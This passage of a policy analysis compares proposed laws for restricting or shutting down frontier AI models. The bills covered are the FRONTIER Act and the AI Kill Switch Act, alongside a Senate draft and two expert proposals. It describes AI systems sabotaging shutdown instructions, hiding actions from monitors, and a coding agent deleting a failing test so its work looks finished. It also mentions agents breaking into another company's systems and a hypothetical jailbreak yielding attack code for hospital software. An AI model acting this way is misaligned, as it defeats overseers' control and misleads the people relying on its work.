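1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts.
2. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time.

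Both kinds of order must describe the danger, set out the restrictions and state the conditions for lifting them. If a repair would remove the danger, the order must describe it. An order can also be narrow, such as one that denies access to unvetted customers or bars a model from performing one function until a particular safeguard is in place. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic described no repair and covered every foreign user.

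The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The department would have to hand over all the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. The developer could also apply at any time to have the order rescinded, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. Breaking an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could also lead to up to ten years in prison.

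The bill would bar judges from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one. The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 could have taken place under a single provisional order, without any ordinary court review. Supporters can fairly say that an emergency order is of little use if a judge can suspend it the same evening. But a company could lose 45 days of sales because of a preliminary judgment that turned out to be wrong, and the bill's section on emergency orders offers no compensation.

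Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop anyone who tried another way. The clause might also cover a White House request, because it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model.

However, officials could easily avoid the clause, which applies only if they act wholly or substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Lutnick again cited the risk from foreign military intelligence and never mentioned a catastrophe, he could argue that the clause didn't apply and use export controls as before. Developers would then have more protection against orders about the gravest dangers than against orders about smaller ones.

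The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban covers requiring approval before release, so no state could set up its own licensing regime for catastrophic risks. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stronger protections, but no new bill text had appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

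### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to stop a system, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security would administer these rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

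The bill covers a system only if training it used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" meant Fable 5 alone, the bill would not have covered Anthropic's newest model in the month when officials wanted to stop it. Officials would presumably count revenue from all of a company's large models, and the agency could settle the question when it updates the definitions each year.

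After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. Covered incidents include:

- a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage
- a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor
- loss of control, which the bill defines broadly as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator didn't intend

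The incident must already have happened, and outside structured testing. A pre-release review is structured testing, so what government testers found in one could not trigger an order. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill might not cover even the Hugging Face attack, because it began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was testing, and the government could answer that the testing stopped being structured once the agents broke into another company's systems.

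The loss-of-control definition, on the other hand, could cover very minor events. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its work looks finished is pursuing a goal nobody intended. Because an order must be proportionate, the department could not order a shutdown over that, but it would still have to decide which of thousands of small failures deserve a response.

An order would have no end date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and the petition would fail if no answer came. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

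In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no current law guarantees that companies can shut their systems down. This makes the duty to keep a working off switch the most useful part of the bill, and the duty would help under any of the other schemes. But it would do little about open weights, because the coverage tests apply to companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar.

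The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. House Democrats had elected Lieu caucus chair eight days earlier, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended.

### The Senate draft and the meaning of a licence

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a broader bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks. According to that report, the draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The draft would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. They had published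 no text by 14 September.

This would be licensing if a developer had to wait for the government's permission to launch. If the developer could launch unless officials objected, the government would instead have a veto, which it would have to justify using. The report does not specify which would apply. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act's shutdown power give the government a veto, since a release stays lawful until an official issues an order. The American AI Security Act requires developers to wait for permission.

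Powers short of licensing can have a similar effect in practice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could forbid a model to operate without a specified filter and renew that order every 90 days, which for that one developer would resemble a licence with conditions. S. 2938, an earlier U.S. Senate bill, would instead ban deployment by any developer that had not met its duties under a federal evaluation programme, including supplying detailed information about the model, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Such compulsory testing becomes licensing only if the developer must also pass the tests.

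The House bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, though members can reintroduce them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, thinks the threat of a presidential veto favours a modest law in the next Congress. On that view, the FRONTIER Act has better prospects than compulsory review by the NSA because the Act leaves most launches alone.

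### Two designs from outside government

Michelle De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, proposes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that every review end in one of five ways. Officials could let the company proceed, proceed with conditions, or deploy the model to a limited group. They could also impose a delay of fixed length while they gather more evidence, or restrict the model under a law that they name. They would have to give written reasons tied to published standards.

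Her plan would also limit how long the review could last and let the company release the model when time ran out. A company that disagreed could appeal to a different government authority. The public would get prompt notice of any restriction and yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed and with what results. De Mooy accepts that some technical findings should stay secret. She points out that the government has long published the encryption strength or computing speed that triggers export controls while keeping its own methods classified.

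The White House could adopt almost all of De Mooy's plan without Congress, which makes it the quickest of these designs to carry out. But without new legislation, the plan gives officials no new power. An official who wanted to restrict a model against the company's wishes would still have to cite a law, and might cite the same export law that Lutnick used. The plan would at least require the official to defend that choice in writing. De Mooy also recognises that reviewing one model at a time, as her plan and most of the bills do, can miss dangers that arise when several agents work together.

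Martijn Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent agency to review AI security, with new legal powers for emergencies. He says officials now choose between ignoring a problem and using blunt tools, and he wants remedies in proportion to the danger. The same process would apply to every developer, and allied governments would eventually recognise one another's reviews.

He expects critics to say that the industry would capture such an agency or that presidents would politicise it. He answers that the present system is already open to capture, because in June the government acted on Amazon's unverified claim about an Anthropic product. This is a strong criticism of how Anthropic was treated, but it doesn't show that a new agency would be harder to influence than the Commerce Department, especially if the president could dismiss its head. An agency with its own testers could at least check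 such a claim before anyone acted on it. But building one would take years, which is too long for an official who has a finding next month.

### A jailbreak three days after launch

Suppose a company launches a hosted model on Monday 1 March 2027, and the model is large enough for every scheme to cover it. On Thursday 4 March, outside researchers tell officials that a jailbreak makes the model write working attack code for software that many hospitals use. The researchers found the jailbreak in their own tests, and nobody is known to have used it in an attack. The company can train a better filter by 18 March.

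In the EU, the AI Office could call the company that day and ask it to switch off the risky functions until the repair is ready. If the company offered to do so, the Commission could make that commitment binding. If the company refused, the Commission could order interim measures, but only if it saw an apparent breach of the Act. A fine would take longer, because even if the Commission sent preliminary findings on 8 March, the company would have until at least 29 March to answer them.

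The American AI Security Act would have applied mainly before the launch. The published account describes no power to reopen a review because of a later jailbreak. If officials treated the new filter as a substantial modification, the company would need a second review before deploying it. That review could last until 17 May, and the flawed version might stay online in the meantime. The Commerce Department could prevent this by exempting urgent safety repairs in its regulations.

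Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could serve a provisional order on 5 March if an attack on hospitals seemed close and serious enough. The order could cover only the hacking functions. If the company had the new filter ready and applied on 18 March to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have to answer by 1 April. The order would lapse by 19 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A restriction until 1 April would last 27 days, nine more than the controls on Fable 5, so a written procedure wouldn't necessarily bring the model back sooner.

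The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't apply on 4 March, because the researchers found the jailbreak in testing. If a criminal used it against a hospital two days later, officials could argue that the model had pursued a goal its developer didn't intend. The company would answer that the model had done what its user asked. If the Secretary of Homeland Security still issued an order on 8 March, the company would have until 10 March to petition. If it got no answer by 15 March, the petition would count as refused.

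Under De Mooy's rules, officials would choose an outcome, such as limited deployment, and explain their choice, but the company could refuse unless the officials also named a law. Rasser's agency would begin by repeating the researchers' test.

| Scheme | Who acts | Time limit | Remedy | Appeal | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, with its AI Office | None for officials | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | EU courts | Officials have no deadline to miss |
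| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days before release, plus up to 30 | Recommendations the developer must generally follow | None in MeriTalk's account | The developer may release |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | Full or partial suspension | Hearing in the department, then federal court after a final order | The order lapses |
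| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | None for the order; five days to answer a petition | Any proportionate step, up to shutdown | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | The petition fails |
| Senate draft | Undecided in September | Undecided | Blocking a release | Federal court | Undecided |
| De Mooy's rules | The reviewing agencies | A published maximum | One of five outcomes, with reasons | Another government authority | The developer may release |
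| Rasser's agency | A new review agency | For Congress to set | Emergency remedies in proportion to the danger | For Congress to set | For Congress to set |

If the company had published the model's weights on 1 March, none of these schemes could reach the copies that people had downloaded by 4 March. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of the model, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them.
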